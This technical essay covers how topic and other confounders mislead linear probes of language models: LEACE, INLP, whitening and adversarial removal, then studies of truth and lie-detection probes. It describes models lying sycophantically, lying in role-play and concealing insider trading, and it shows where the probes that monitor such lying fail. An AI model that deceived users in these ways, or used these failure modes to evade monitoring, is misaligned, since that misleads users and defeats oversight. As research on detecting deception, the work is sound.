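In a confounded dataset, including the test messages in a plain topic average can push a probe's score below chance, even though the average uses no labels.

Suppose the helpline's activations are pure noise, 768 independent numbers per message, so that no probe should beat an AUROC of 0.5. Each topic has 80 training messages and 20 test messages, with the same share of urgent messages in both sets. If the staff subtract a topic average computed from all 100 messages, every medical training message has a hundredth of each medical test message subtracted from it. Most of those training messages are urgent, so the class-mean direction points slightly away from the medical test messages. In plumbing, where most training messages are non-urgent, it points slightly towards the test messages. Test messages on mostly urgent topics therefore score lower,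 and the expected AUROC is about 0.33. If the staff compute the averages from the training messages alone, the expected AUROC returns to 0.5.

Researchers who decode what someone is seeing or thinking from recordings of brain activity have the same problem. *Family lexicon*, a study of how the brain represents familiar people and places, controls for the length of their names. For each split, it fits a regression from name length to the brain data on the training set only, then uses the residuals in both the training and test sets. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* uses a cross-validated version of this regression to remove eight confounders, including brightness and contrast, from magnetic recordings of the brain. Topic-mean subtraction is the special case of this method in which the confounders are indicators of each text's topic. The general method also handles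 quantities such as text length, provided that their effect on the activations is linear.

A topic absent from training has no training average to subtract. Centring it on its own unlabelled messages, as described earlier, is harder in real use because the monitor would first have to collect some messages and group them by topic.

### Erasing topic with INLP and LEACE

Concept erasure applies one transformation to every activation, without needing to know the text's topic. An early method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

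1. Train a linear classifier to predict the topic.
2. Remove the component of every activation that lies along the classifier's weights.
3. Repeat with a new classifier until none can predict the topic.

In the toy example with two topics, the first number is 2 for medicine and −2 for plumbing, and the second is 1 for urgent messages and 0 for others. INLP's first classifier uses the first number, which the projection then sets to zero. But 80% of medical messages are urgent and 80% of plumbing messages are not, so a second classifier can still predict the topic from the second number with 80% accuracy. INLP then removes the second number too, which leaves no information about urgency for a probe to use.

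*LEACE* (2023) derived a method that erases a concept in a single step. It proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss (a class that includes the logistic loss), exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. The method, also called LEACE, makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

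Here $W$ is a whitening transformation, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the whitened directions that are correlated with the topic labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the part of an activation that is linearly related to topic.

For two topics it reduces to something that can be worked by hand. Let $c$ be the covariance between the activations and a topic label of 1 for medicine and −1 for plumbing, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. Then

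$$r(x) = x - c\,\frac{c^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mathbb{E}[X])}{c^\top\Sigma^{-1}c}$$

The average medical message in the toy data is $(2,\ 0.8)$ and the average plumbing message is $(-2,\ 0.2)$, so $c = (2,\ 0.3)$. With

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

the formula turns $(x_1, x_2)$ into $(0,\ x_2 - 0.15x_1)$. The four kinds of message become:

| Message | Before | After LEACE |
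|---|---|---|
| Medicine, urgent | (2, 1) | (0, 0.7) |
| Medicine, not urgent | (2, 0) | (0, −0.3) |
| Plumbing, urgent | (−2, 1) | (0, 1.3) |
| Plumbing, not urgent | (−2, 0) | (0, 0.3) |

Both topics now average $(0,\ 0.5)$. These values differ from those given by topic-mean subtraction only by a constant 0.5, because the first number identifies the topic exactly. LEACE has therefore also removed the difference in urgency between the topics.

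LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP. *LEACE* compared the two methods on erasing part of speech from BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions for the 18 tags.

The guarantee covers linear predictors on the data used to fit the eraser. A non-linear probe may still find the topic, and sampling error leaves some linear signal in new texts. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the squared size of this leftover signal grows with the ratio of dimensions to fitting examples. It also notes that a linear probe trained on the erased fitting data has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so that result is not evidence that the erasure will work on other data.

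### When the property and the topic are correlated

LEACE made the topics' averages equal in the toy data, but someone who knows which messages are urgent can still tell the topic from the remaining number. Among urgent messages, that number is 0.7 for medicine and 1.3 for plumbing. Among the others, it is −0.3 for medicine and 0.3 for plumbing.

He and colleagues prove that if topic and urgency are correlated, no set of activations can keep linear probes from detecting topic both overall and within each urgency label while preserving a linear signal of urgency. If medical messages are urgent more often than plumbing messages, activations that carry this signal must differ on average between the two topics, unless an opposite difference offsets this. LEACE makes the averages equal by introducing that opposite difference within each urgency label.

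Their main application is privacy. A hospital wants to share representations of chest X-rays for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without revealing which patients had a chest tube. In their 19,237 images, 88% of those with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts a tube with an AUROC of about 0.89. After LEACE, tubes were still detectable among images with the same diagnosis, even though an attacker using only the representations scored below 0.89 overall, which on its own would suggest successful erasure.

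They propose a variant called TC-LEACE, which removes only the differences that remain within each label. Adapted to the helpline, it would compare urgent medical messages with urgent plumbing messages, and do the same for non-urgent ones. In the toy data it turns every urgent message into $(1.2,\ 1)$ and every other message into $(-1.2,\ 0)$, whatever the topic, which is what an urgency probe needs. On the X-rays, TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that a linear pneumothorax classifier had lost under LEACE, and it kept the leakage within each diagnosis close to LEACE's level. Fitting TC-LEACE requires labels for both topic and property, and enough examples of every combination.

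An experiment in *LEACE* shows a related problem with training a new classifier after erasure. The task was to predict people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. Erasing gender from BERT's activations lowered accuracy only slightly, from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the difference went back up to 0.158. Researchers running a probing study would normally train the probe after erasure, so they should expect a result like the refitted classifier's.

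*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) criticizes methods that use a trained classifier to find what to remove. The paper proves that such a classifier can use correlated features even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. This happens when the correlated features help with the examples nearest to the boundary, because using them widens the margin between the classes. INLP then projects along a direction that combines both kinds of features, which damages useful features and mixes the concept into what remains. In experiments on synthetic and real text, INLP removed more of the useful features as the correlation grew, until the main classifier was no better than guessing.

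LEACE doesn't train a classifier, so the argument about margins doesn't apply to it, but it still does a milder version of the damage in the toy example. Erasure changes the second number from $x_2$, which held only urgency, to $x_2 - 0.15x_1$, which mixes urgency and topic.

### Why a new topic can survive erasure

An eraser fitted on ten topics removes at most nine directions, the ones along which those topics' averages differ. If a new topic's average differs in another direction, the eraser leaves that difference in place. Suppose the toy activations had a third number that was zero for medicine and plumbing but 2 for parking. An eraser fitted on medicine and plumbing would leave that number unchanged because it is the same for both topics.

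The eraser removes more of a new topic when that topic resembles the ones it was fitted on. If the new topic's contribution pointed in a random direction in BERT's 768-dimensional space, erasing nine dimensions would remove about 1% of its squared length. Dentistry would probably lose much more if medicine were a training topic. Researchers can measure this by fitting the eraser on some topics and testing how well a new linear probe separates the others after erasure.

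This leftover difference shifts all the new topic's scores by the same amount, so it matters mostly for the alarm threshold. Erasing the topic averages also doesn't specifically remove $e_t$, the part of urgency unique to each topic, so a probe trained after erasure still needs testing on held-out topics.

### Methods that need no topic labels

In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) estimated the groups from the activations themselves. They worked with contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a truth probe without labels. CCS takes pairs of texts that give opposite answers to a question and searches for a direction along which one answer is probably true and the other probably false. Any other prominent difference between the pairs can satisfy this requirement.

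Cluster-Norm averages the two activations in each pair, which largely cancels the difference between a true answer and a false one. It then clusters the averages. Within each cluster, it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, separately for the two kinds of answer. The CCS probe trains on the result.

The team tested cluster normalisation on film reviews with one of two random words added to each prompt. On Mistral-7B, it raised the average accuracy of CCS from 0.53 to 0.77, while a probe trained with labels reached 0.94. When the prompts contained the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, CCS accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.77. Cluster normalisation improved a simpler unsupervised method by 30 points with the random words but by only one point with Alice's opinion. It made almost no difference on true and false claims with no added distraction.

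The random words and Alice's randomly chosen opinions were unrelated to the reviews' sentiment, so the experiments show that the method can remove a distraction but don't test it on a confounder. If one cluster held mostly favourable reviews, subtracting its mean would also remove part of the signal, as it does with topics.

Whitening needs neither topic labels nor clusters. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, begin with the usual penalty on large weights. In a direction where activations vary widely, a small weight is enough to change the score a lot, so the penalty favours such directions. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$ and $v_j$ is the probe's weight there after rescaling to equal variance, the penalty is proportional to

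$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

In the toy data, topic has a variance of 4 and urgency 0.25. If we ignore their correlation, relying on urgency incurs 16 times the L2 penalty of relying equally on topic. Whitening the activations before training makes the penalties equal.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard datasets and measured accuracy on the worst group, where each group is a combination of label and confounder. On Waterbirds, where a bird's type is correlated with the background, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed activations. It also helped on CelebA, where hair colour is correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a language dataset in which words like "not" are correlated with contradiction. They suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature there, and may be partly needed for the task.

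Topic probably varies widely in a language model's activations, for the reasons given at the start, so it seems a good candidate for whitening, but none of the three datasets tests this. Even after whitening, using topic can still improve the probe's predictions if the evidence for the property is weak. The paper derives the weights of a whitened probe in a simple model with one genuine feature and one confounder. If the confounder matches the label 90% of the time and both features have very little noise, the probe gives the confounder about 2% as much weight as the genuine feature. If the noise is as large as the signal in both, this rises to 59%. Whitening also magnifies directions with almost no variance, which may contain only noise when the dataset is small. Holstege and colleagues reduce this problem by using a corrected estimate of the variances.

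SHIFT, which Samuel Marks and others proposed in 2024, relies on a person's judgement. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature a classifier depends on, someone looks at the texts that activate it, and deletes the feature if it seems irrelevant to the task. The feature in Palit and colleagues' sentiment probe that seemed to track the domain of the text would be an obvious candidate for deletion. A feature for "bleeding" would be harder to judge, because it indicates both medicine and urgency.

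### Training against an adversary

Adversarial removal changes the representation during training. An encoder turns each text into a vector, and one classifier uses the vector for the main task. A second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict the unwanted attribute from the same vector. Training adjusts the encoder to make the first classifier more accurate and the adversary less accurate. If the language model is frozen, researchers would put a new trainable layer between the activations and the probe.

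An attribute can remain in a network's vectors even when an adversary trained to predict it does no better than chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained networks to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary was trained to predict the author's race, gender or age. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, of the same design as the adversary, on its vectors. This classifier predicted race with 56.0% accuracy from the sentiment network and 63.1% from the mention network. It predicted gender with 58.5% accuracy and age with 57.3%.

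A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, asked whether the recovered information was specific to the original tweets. They repeated the gender and age experiments and tested the resulting classifiers on tweets by other authors in the same collection, where accuracy was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On other collections, including blogs, hotel reviews and a new sample of tweets, accuracy for gender was between 48.3% and 52.6%. Accuracy for age was also close to chance, except on blogs, where it was 55.1%. Even without adversarial training, the age classifier's accuracy fell from 67.9% on the original collection to about 51% or less elsewhere.

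Barrett and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned correlations specific to one sample. They say their results don't settle whether adversarial removal is a good method. They didn't retest race, which Elazar and Goldberg's classifier had recovered with 59.7% accuracy from 166,000 tweets that weren't used in the adversarial training.

The transfer test also does not show whether the vectors encode gender differently in the new collections. Checking this would require training a new classifier for each collection.

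Kumar and colleagues also find a weakness in the adversarial objective itself. In their two-dimensional example, two representations both reduce the adversary to 50% accuracy on gender while allowing perfect prediction of profession. One uses only the profession feature, and the other also uses gender but separates the professions by a wider margin. Training produces the second because of its wider margin, so the final classifier uses gender.

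### Testing whether the model uses the direction

Even after topic is removed, showing that the model uses the property still takes an intervention, in which researchers change the activations while the model is running and see what happens to its output. If $w$ is the probe's direction, ablation removes the component along it, while steering adds a multiple of it:

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - \frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha w$$

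Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from a model's activations in a kind of ablation called amnesic probing. The result depends on the method of erasure. When *LEACE* repeated the experiment, INLP had its largest effect on BERT's word predictions at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect before layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, so its effect may come from losing information other than part of speech. Kumar and colleagues similarly object that INLP can damage a classifier that never used the concept, and a researcher would then mistake the drop in accuracy for evidence that it did.

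Researchers often remove random directions as a control. In another experiment in *LEACE*, erasing part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated the model's reliance on part of speech.

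Random directions show whether any change of the same size would have had the same effect, but not whether the effect comes from topic. Take the toy class-mean probe with direction $(2.4,\ 1)$, and suppose the model ignores urgency and recommends calling an ambulance whenever the first number, topic, is above 1. Ablating the probe's direction changes an urgent medical message from $(2,\ 1)$ to about $(-0.06,\ 0.14)$, and the recommendation disappears. Steering a plumbing message along the same direction can make the recommendation appear. Both results look like evidence that the model uses urgency, and a random direction would usually have a smaller effect.

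The researcher can catch the mistake with a topic-matched control. This involves taking the average difference between medical and plumbing messages of equal urgency, which lies along $(1,\ 0)$ in the toy example, and repeating the intervention with it. For steering, the control should change topic by as much as the probe's direction does, so $(2.4,\ 0)$ is the right comparison for $(2.4,\ 1)$. Both have the same effect on the ambulance recommendation, so the urgency component adds nothing to it. In a real model, where the components are unknown, the researcher can scale the control until both interventions change a separate topic probe's score by the same amount.

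The reverse test uses a direction from matched pairs, here $(0,\ 1)$. Ablating it leaves the medical message at $(2,\ 0)$, and the model still recommends an ambulance. A real model might also respond to urgency through another direction or at a later layer. An ablation with no effect therefore shows only that the output didn't depend on that direction where the researcher removed it.

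## A hard case: probes for truth and lying

Truth is easier to separate from subject matter than most properties are, because anyone can write a true and a false statement about the same thing. Researchers have tested truth probes on held-out topics since 2023. The better ones pass, but many of these still fail on new kinds of lies or when telling the truth means breaking an instruction.

### Truth on unseen topics

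Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics, they filled in sentences from a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and made false versions by taking the value from another row. For the sixth, general scientific facts, they used ChatGPT to generate true statements and their opposites. About half the statements were true, so always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

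They trained a small neural network on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth:

| Held-out topic | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | Llama-2-7b, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

The same kind of classifier averaged only 54% when it used BERT's sentence embeddings, so the wording of the statements revealed little about whether they were true. The averages are slightly too high because they come from the best of five layers, chosen by accuracy on the held-out topics. The paper gives no score for new statements on the training topics, so it's also unclear how much accuracy the probes lost by changing topic. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the models were trained on more text about cities and companies than about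 animals and elements. Training a new probe on the elements alone would have tested this.

Later studies haven't always tested on held-out topics. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) used the same classifier design but drew its folds at random across topics, so its cross-validation doesn't test transfer to new topics.

Azaria and Mitchell also tried their probes on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The probe for the layer that had done best on held-out topics was only 60% accurate on these statements, although its AUROC was 0.72. Part of the problem was the threshold, since the probes classified about 70% of the statements as true when only 49% were. Setting a new threshold on some of the generated statements raised that probe's accuracy to 66% on the rest, and the probe for another layer reached 71%.

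### The word "not"

These same probes failed when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements, and no choice of topics would have revealed that fault.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out a geometric explanation. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for one with "not". They model the activation of a statement on topic $i$ as

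$$\mu_i + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $t_G$ is a general truth direction and $t_P$ is a direction that reverses when the statement is negated. A probe trained only on ordinary statements can't tell $t_G$ from $t_P$, so it learns their sum. This is the XOR case described earlier, with negation in place of topic. Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions.

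With both affirmative and negated statements in the training data, logistic regression on LLaMA3-8B was 94.6% accurate on held-out topics. A class-mean probe reached 92.2%, and the paper's own method, which estimates $t_G$ explicitly, reached 93.9%. The negated statements account for only part of the improvement over the 2023 results, because the model was also newer and the datasets were cleaner.

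Topic can't explain the 94.6% result. Inserting "not" reverses a statement's label, so half the statements on every topic are true, and words specific to the training topics don't help on a new topic. The negated statements also make likelihood a less useful cue, since adding "not" reversed the correlation between likelihood and truth in Marks and Tegmark's Spanish data.

The probes may still have picked up some topic-specific signals. When Bürger and colleagues removed both truth directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it didn't work on other topics.

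They then tested the probes on lies told during role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent who really needs a sale is selling a house with hidden termites. In the matching honest scenario, the house has no infestation. LLaMA3-8B generated 208 replies, and the first author kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. Logistic regression, which had been the most accurate method on new topics, fell to 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points between training samples. The class-mean probe scored 90.5% and the method based on $t_G$ scored 93.8%, so choosing a probe by its accuracy on held-out topics would have meant choosing the least accurate of the three on this test.

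Even the 93.8% is hard to interpret. The agent denies a pest problem in almost the same words in both versions of the scenario, so the evidence of a lie has to come from the prompt. But the prompt for the lie also includes the pressure to sell. A probe that detects an incentive to lie could do well here without detecting the lie.

### From one dataset to another

Accuracy fell further when researchers changed the whole dataset. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on Llama-2-7b-chat's activations using TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions for measuring whether models answer truthfully. The probe was 82.3% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but averaged 54.4% on eight other datasets, which covered sentence completion, short factual questions and summaries. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% accuracy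 on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

When Liu and colleagues instead fine-tuned the entire model on TruthfulQA, its accuracy fell in the same way, from 79.5% to 56.5%, so the problem doesn't seem to lie in the activations or the use of a linear probe. Both classifiers learned a pattern that was largely specific to TruthfulQA.

They next trained a probe on data drawn from a collection of 49 datasets. They kept the eight test datasets, and all others of the same kinds, out of training and did not use them to choose the probe's settings. Accuracy on these unfamiliar tasks rose to about 70%, 14 points higher than with the probe trained on a single dataset. The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since an average of only ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance.

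The source of the wrong answers is a possible confounder. Many of the original datasets contained only correct answers, so GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote plausible false ones. If the same is true of the test datasets, a probe could gain accuracy on new tasks by recognising GPT's style. Testing on datasets where the same author wrote both the right and wrong answers would show how much of the 70% accuracy remains.

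The transfer problem also appears in newer models and on datasets other than TruthfulQA. In August 2026, a forum author reported a replication on small models in which probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 within datasets but 0.468 across them, no better than guessing. This is one author's work, so it adds only modest support, but the pattern matches what Liu and colleagues found.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

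When a probe trained on one dataset fails on another, it is rarely clear why, because datasets differ in so many ways. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more orderly by building a dataset for each of five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They also added two kinds of lying.

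For *sycophantic lying*, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted its reply as a lie. For *expectation-inverted lying*, they told the model to play a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expects falsehoods, so they labelled true statements as lies.

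On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, and on some older tests of deception, such as one in which a model conceals insider trading. They scored about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

The labels account for much of that inversion. In the expectation-inverted data, true statements are labelled as lies, so a probe that had learned only literal truth would score 0 on ordinary statements. The probe scored 0.28, so it seems to have learned a mixture of literal truth, with its sign reversed, and something else that separates the two classes. Similarly, the ordinary truth probes would have scored close to 0 on these labels, rather than 0.55, if they had continued to track literal truth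 under the dishonest-person prompt.

Sycophantic lies raise a different problem. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its actual belief, but a model might change its answer because it takes a mathematics PhD's opinion as evidence. The second answer would then express a revised belief, and a truth probe would be right not to flag it.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each as the best individual probe. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it. The result proves that a single direction can separate honest from dishonest text in all of these datasets, but not that they share a common signal. If seven datasets each encoded honesty along a separate, perpendicular direction, the sum of those directions would also separate the classes in all seven, but it would be useless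 on an eighth.

This general direction also can't measure literal truth. To succeed everywhere, the probe must give high scores to true statements in ordinary text and to false ones under the dishonest-person prompt. It could do that by detecting whether the text fits the context.

Ying and colleagues accept that the general direction might be a sum of more specific ones. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along most of the dataset-specific directions, the model became slightly more likely to prefer right answers to wrong ones on factual questions. Steering along the general direction made it slightly less likely to do so. However, the test used only factual questions, which favours directions learned from facts.

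They also report that a measure of similarity between two probes predicts almost perfectly how well one will transfer to the other's data ($R^2 = 0.98$). For probes with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations, it is

$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Probe B was trained on that kind of data and separates it almost perfectly, so a probe whose scores correlate strongly with B's must separate it well too. The high $R^2$ is therefore mostly to be expected. The measure also can't be used to anticipate problems with a new kind of lie, because computing it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

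Part of the gap between sycophancy and the rest seems to arise when developers train a model to be an assistant. Probes for the basic kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which has not had that training, but only 0.62 in the chat version. A probe validated on one version of a model may therefore not work on the next.

### Lies told in character

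In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a model as lying when it denies the Moon landing while playing a conspiracy theorist, even though the prompt asked for that role. They define lying relative to the beliefs that the model consistently expresses as an ordinary assistant, because a false answer misinforms the user whatever the reason for it. This is nearly the reverse of Ying and colleagues' rule for expectation-inverted lies. If a model told to be dishonest says that water boils at 100°C at sea level, Ying and colleagues call the statement a lie and von Klinski and colleagues call it honest, so no probe could satisfy both definitions on that statement.

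Their dataset has 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters. Five characters were people one might meet (such as an astrologer), five came from fiction, and five held outdated beliefs (such as a medieval physician). An automatic filter removed some items, and the first author checked all the rest.

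In this form, truthfulness is completely confounded with the prompt. All the truthful answers follow the assistant prompt and all the false ones follow a character prompt, so a classifier that used only the prompt would have an AUROC of 1. In 83% of pairs, Llama's truthful answer was also more likely than its false one, with each answer's likelihood computed under the prompt that produced it.

von Klinski and colleagues removed the first confounder by inserting both answers after the same character prompt. The probe now sees the conspiracy theorist's prompt followed either by a denial of the Moon landing or by the assistant's statement that it was real. This *shared persona prompt* reverses two other correlations. The true answer is now the less likely one, and it is also the one that disobeys the prompt.

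### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

They then built three smaller test sets, each of which sets truth against one suspected confounder:

- *Likelihood* (200 responses). The model plays a quiz in which wrong answers earn points, with a history of mostly wrong answers. By the last question, it finds the wrong answer more likely than the right one in every case.
- *Persona belief* (200 responses). The prompt introduces a character such as Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree. The true answer contradicts her belief.
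- *Compliance* (400 responses). The model must put its answer to a sum in square brackets. The right answer appears in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones.

These are wrong-way test sets like those described earlier, but for confounders unrelated to subject matter. The table gives the AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five of the nine earlier probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues trained. Values below 0.5 mean the probe tends to rank the false answer as more truthful.

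| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
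| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The second row shows the effect of the prompt most clearly. In that probe's training data, the honest and dishonest examples contain the same facts and differ only in the instruction before them. The probe scores 0.862 when the prompt reveals the label and below chance when the prompt is the same for both answers.

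Such failures could just mean that probes work badly on text the model didn't write under that prompt. To check, von Klinski and colleagues instead inserted both answers after the assistant prompt, which is just as artificial for one of the answers. The "Did you lie?" probe's score rose from 0.328 to 0.991, and the average over all ten probes from 0.676 to 0.798. The direction of the confounders therefore seems to matter more than the artificial text.

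On the compliance test, eight of the nine earlier probes scored below 0.5. The ninth scored 0.956, but its results were inverted on other tests, including persona belief, where it scored 0, so it can't serve as a lie detector either.

Compliance doesn't explain all the failures with characters, though. The probe in the fifth row has the worst compliance score in the table but the best score of any earlier probe under a shared persona prompt, where answering truthfully again means disobeying the prompt. Putting an answer in the wrong brackets is a narrow kind of disobedience, and a probe may respond to it differently from a refusal to play a character.

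On Gemma 4, by contrast, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 under a shared persona prompt, so something other than those three confounders must have caused the low score. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that other confounders are still undiscovered, and they warn that these might make their own probe fail too.

### A probe trained against the confounders

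The new probe starts from the data in the table's first row, simple facts with and without "not", and adds a third topic, the symbols of chemical elements. More importantly, it adds a third format, in which the true answer always goes against the system prompt. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both answers go into the training set, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. In these examples, the model gives the true answer less than 1% of the combined probability of the two answers.

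The earlier calculation for evaluation and format shows why this could help, if $d$ now stands for truth and $h$ for compliance. When a user asks for a fact, only true statements comply, so a class-mean probe again learns $d + h$. Suppose $d$ has length 1 and $h$ has length 1.5. On the compliance test, the probe then scores the true, disobedient answer 1 and the false, obedient answer 2.25, so it ranks the false answer higher in every pair.

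Now suppose that a third of the training examples reverse the relation, as they do in the new data. Two-thirds of the true answers comply, compared with one-third of the false ones, so the difference between the class means is

$$d + \tfrac{2}{3}h - \tfrac{1}{3}h = d + \tfrac{1}{3}h$$

The scores become 1 and 0.75, which is the right order. The new probe uses logistic regression, which can reduce the weight on compliance further because compliance no longer predicts the label reliably.

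The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are therefore weak evidence that the probe detects truth in general. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe's training data around those confounders and call the result unsurprising. The shared persona prompt is a better test because its characters and questions were new to the probe, but the true answer is still unlikely and non-compliant, as in the added examples. The persona belief test is the most independent of the three because the training data contain no character with a false belief.

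The difference seems to come from the added format. A version trained without the chemical elements scored 0.975 under shared persona prompts, compared with 0.976 for the full version and 0.885 for the earlier probe, which was trained on the same two topics.

The new probe was less reliable on the other models than its averages suggest. On Gemma 3, it averaged 0.900 under shared persona prompts, while the probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt averaged 0.934. For the British wizard from the Harry Potter books, the new probe scored 0.693. A fictional character was the hardest case on every model, perhaps because models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one. All the conversations were also a single turn long, but a model may drift into a character gradually.

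### One broad probe or many narrow ones

Researchers draw opposite lessons from these failures. Some argue for training a probe on as many kinds of dishonesty as possible, so that no confounder holds throughout the data. The strongest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who measured a 14-point gain on tasks absent from training. Ying and colleagues also had success with joint training, but their evidence is weaker because it covers only kinds of lying included in training. FIBS offers similar breadth on a larger scale, with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. If variety matters more than volume, as Liu and colleagues found, the 28 families matter more than the number of transcripts.

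Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue instead for a separate probe for each kind of deception. Their probes have the same design as the second row of the table. The model sees a factual statement after an honest instruction and after a dishonest one, and the probe learns to tell the two situations apart. They wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and telling white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B:

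| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The standard honest and dishonest instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe for everything, chosen on a small validation set | 0.721 |
| The best specialised probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure overstates the benefit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset by its score on that same dataset. To check how much of a probe's lead was luck, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the differences between probes are partly real, but an operator who had to choose a probe in advance would gain less than the 0.108 in the table.

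A second check used 16 artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of them but was among the best three on only eight. That is more than the three expected by chance, but fewer than there would be if each kind of deception had its own distinct signal. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the probes partly detect a shared intention to deceive.

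They also report that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores among 2,000 probes, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. The design nearly guarantees this result, because the same facts follow both instructions and their content therefore cancels out, as topic does in a matched pair. The result is thus little evidence against collecting broader data. Liu and colleagues instead varied the tasks and the ways an answer could be wrong.

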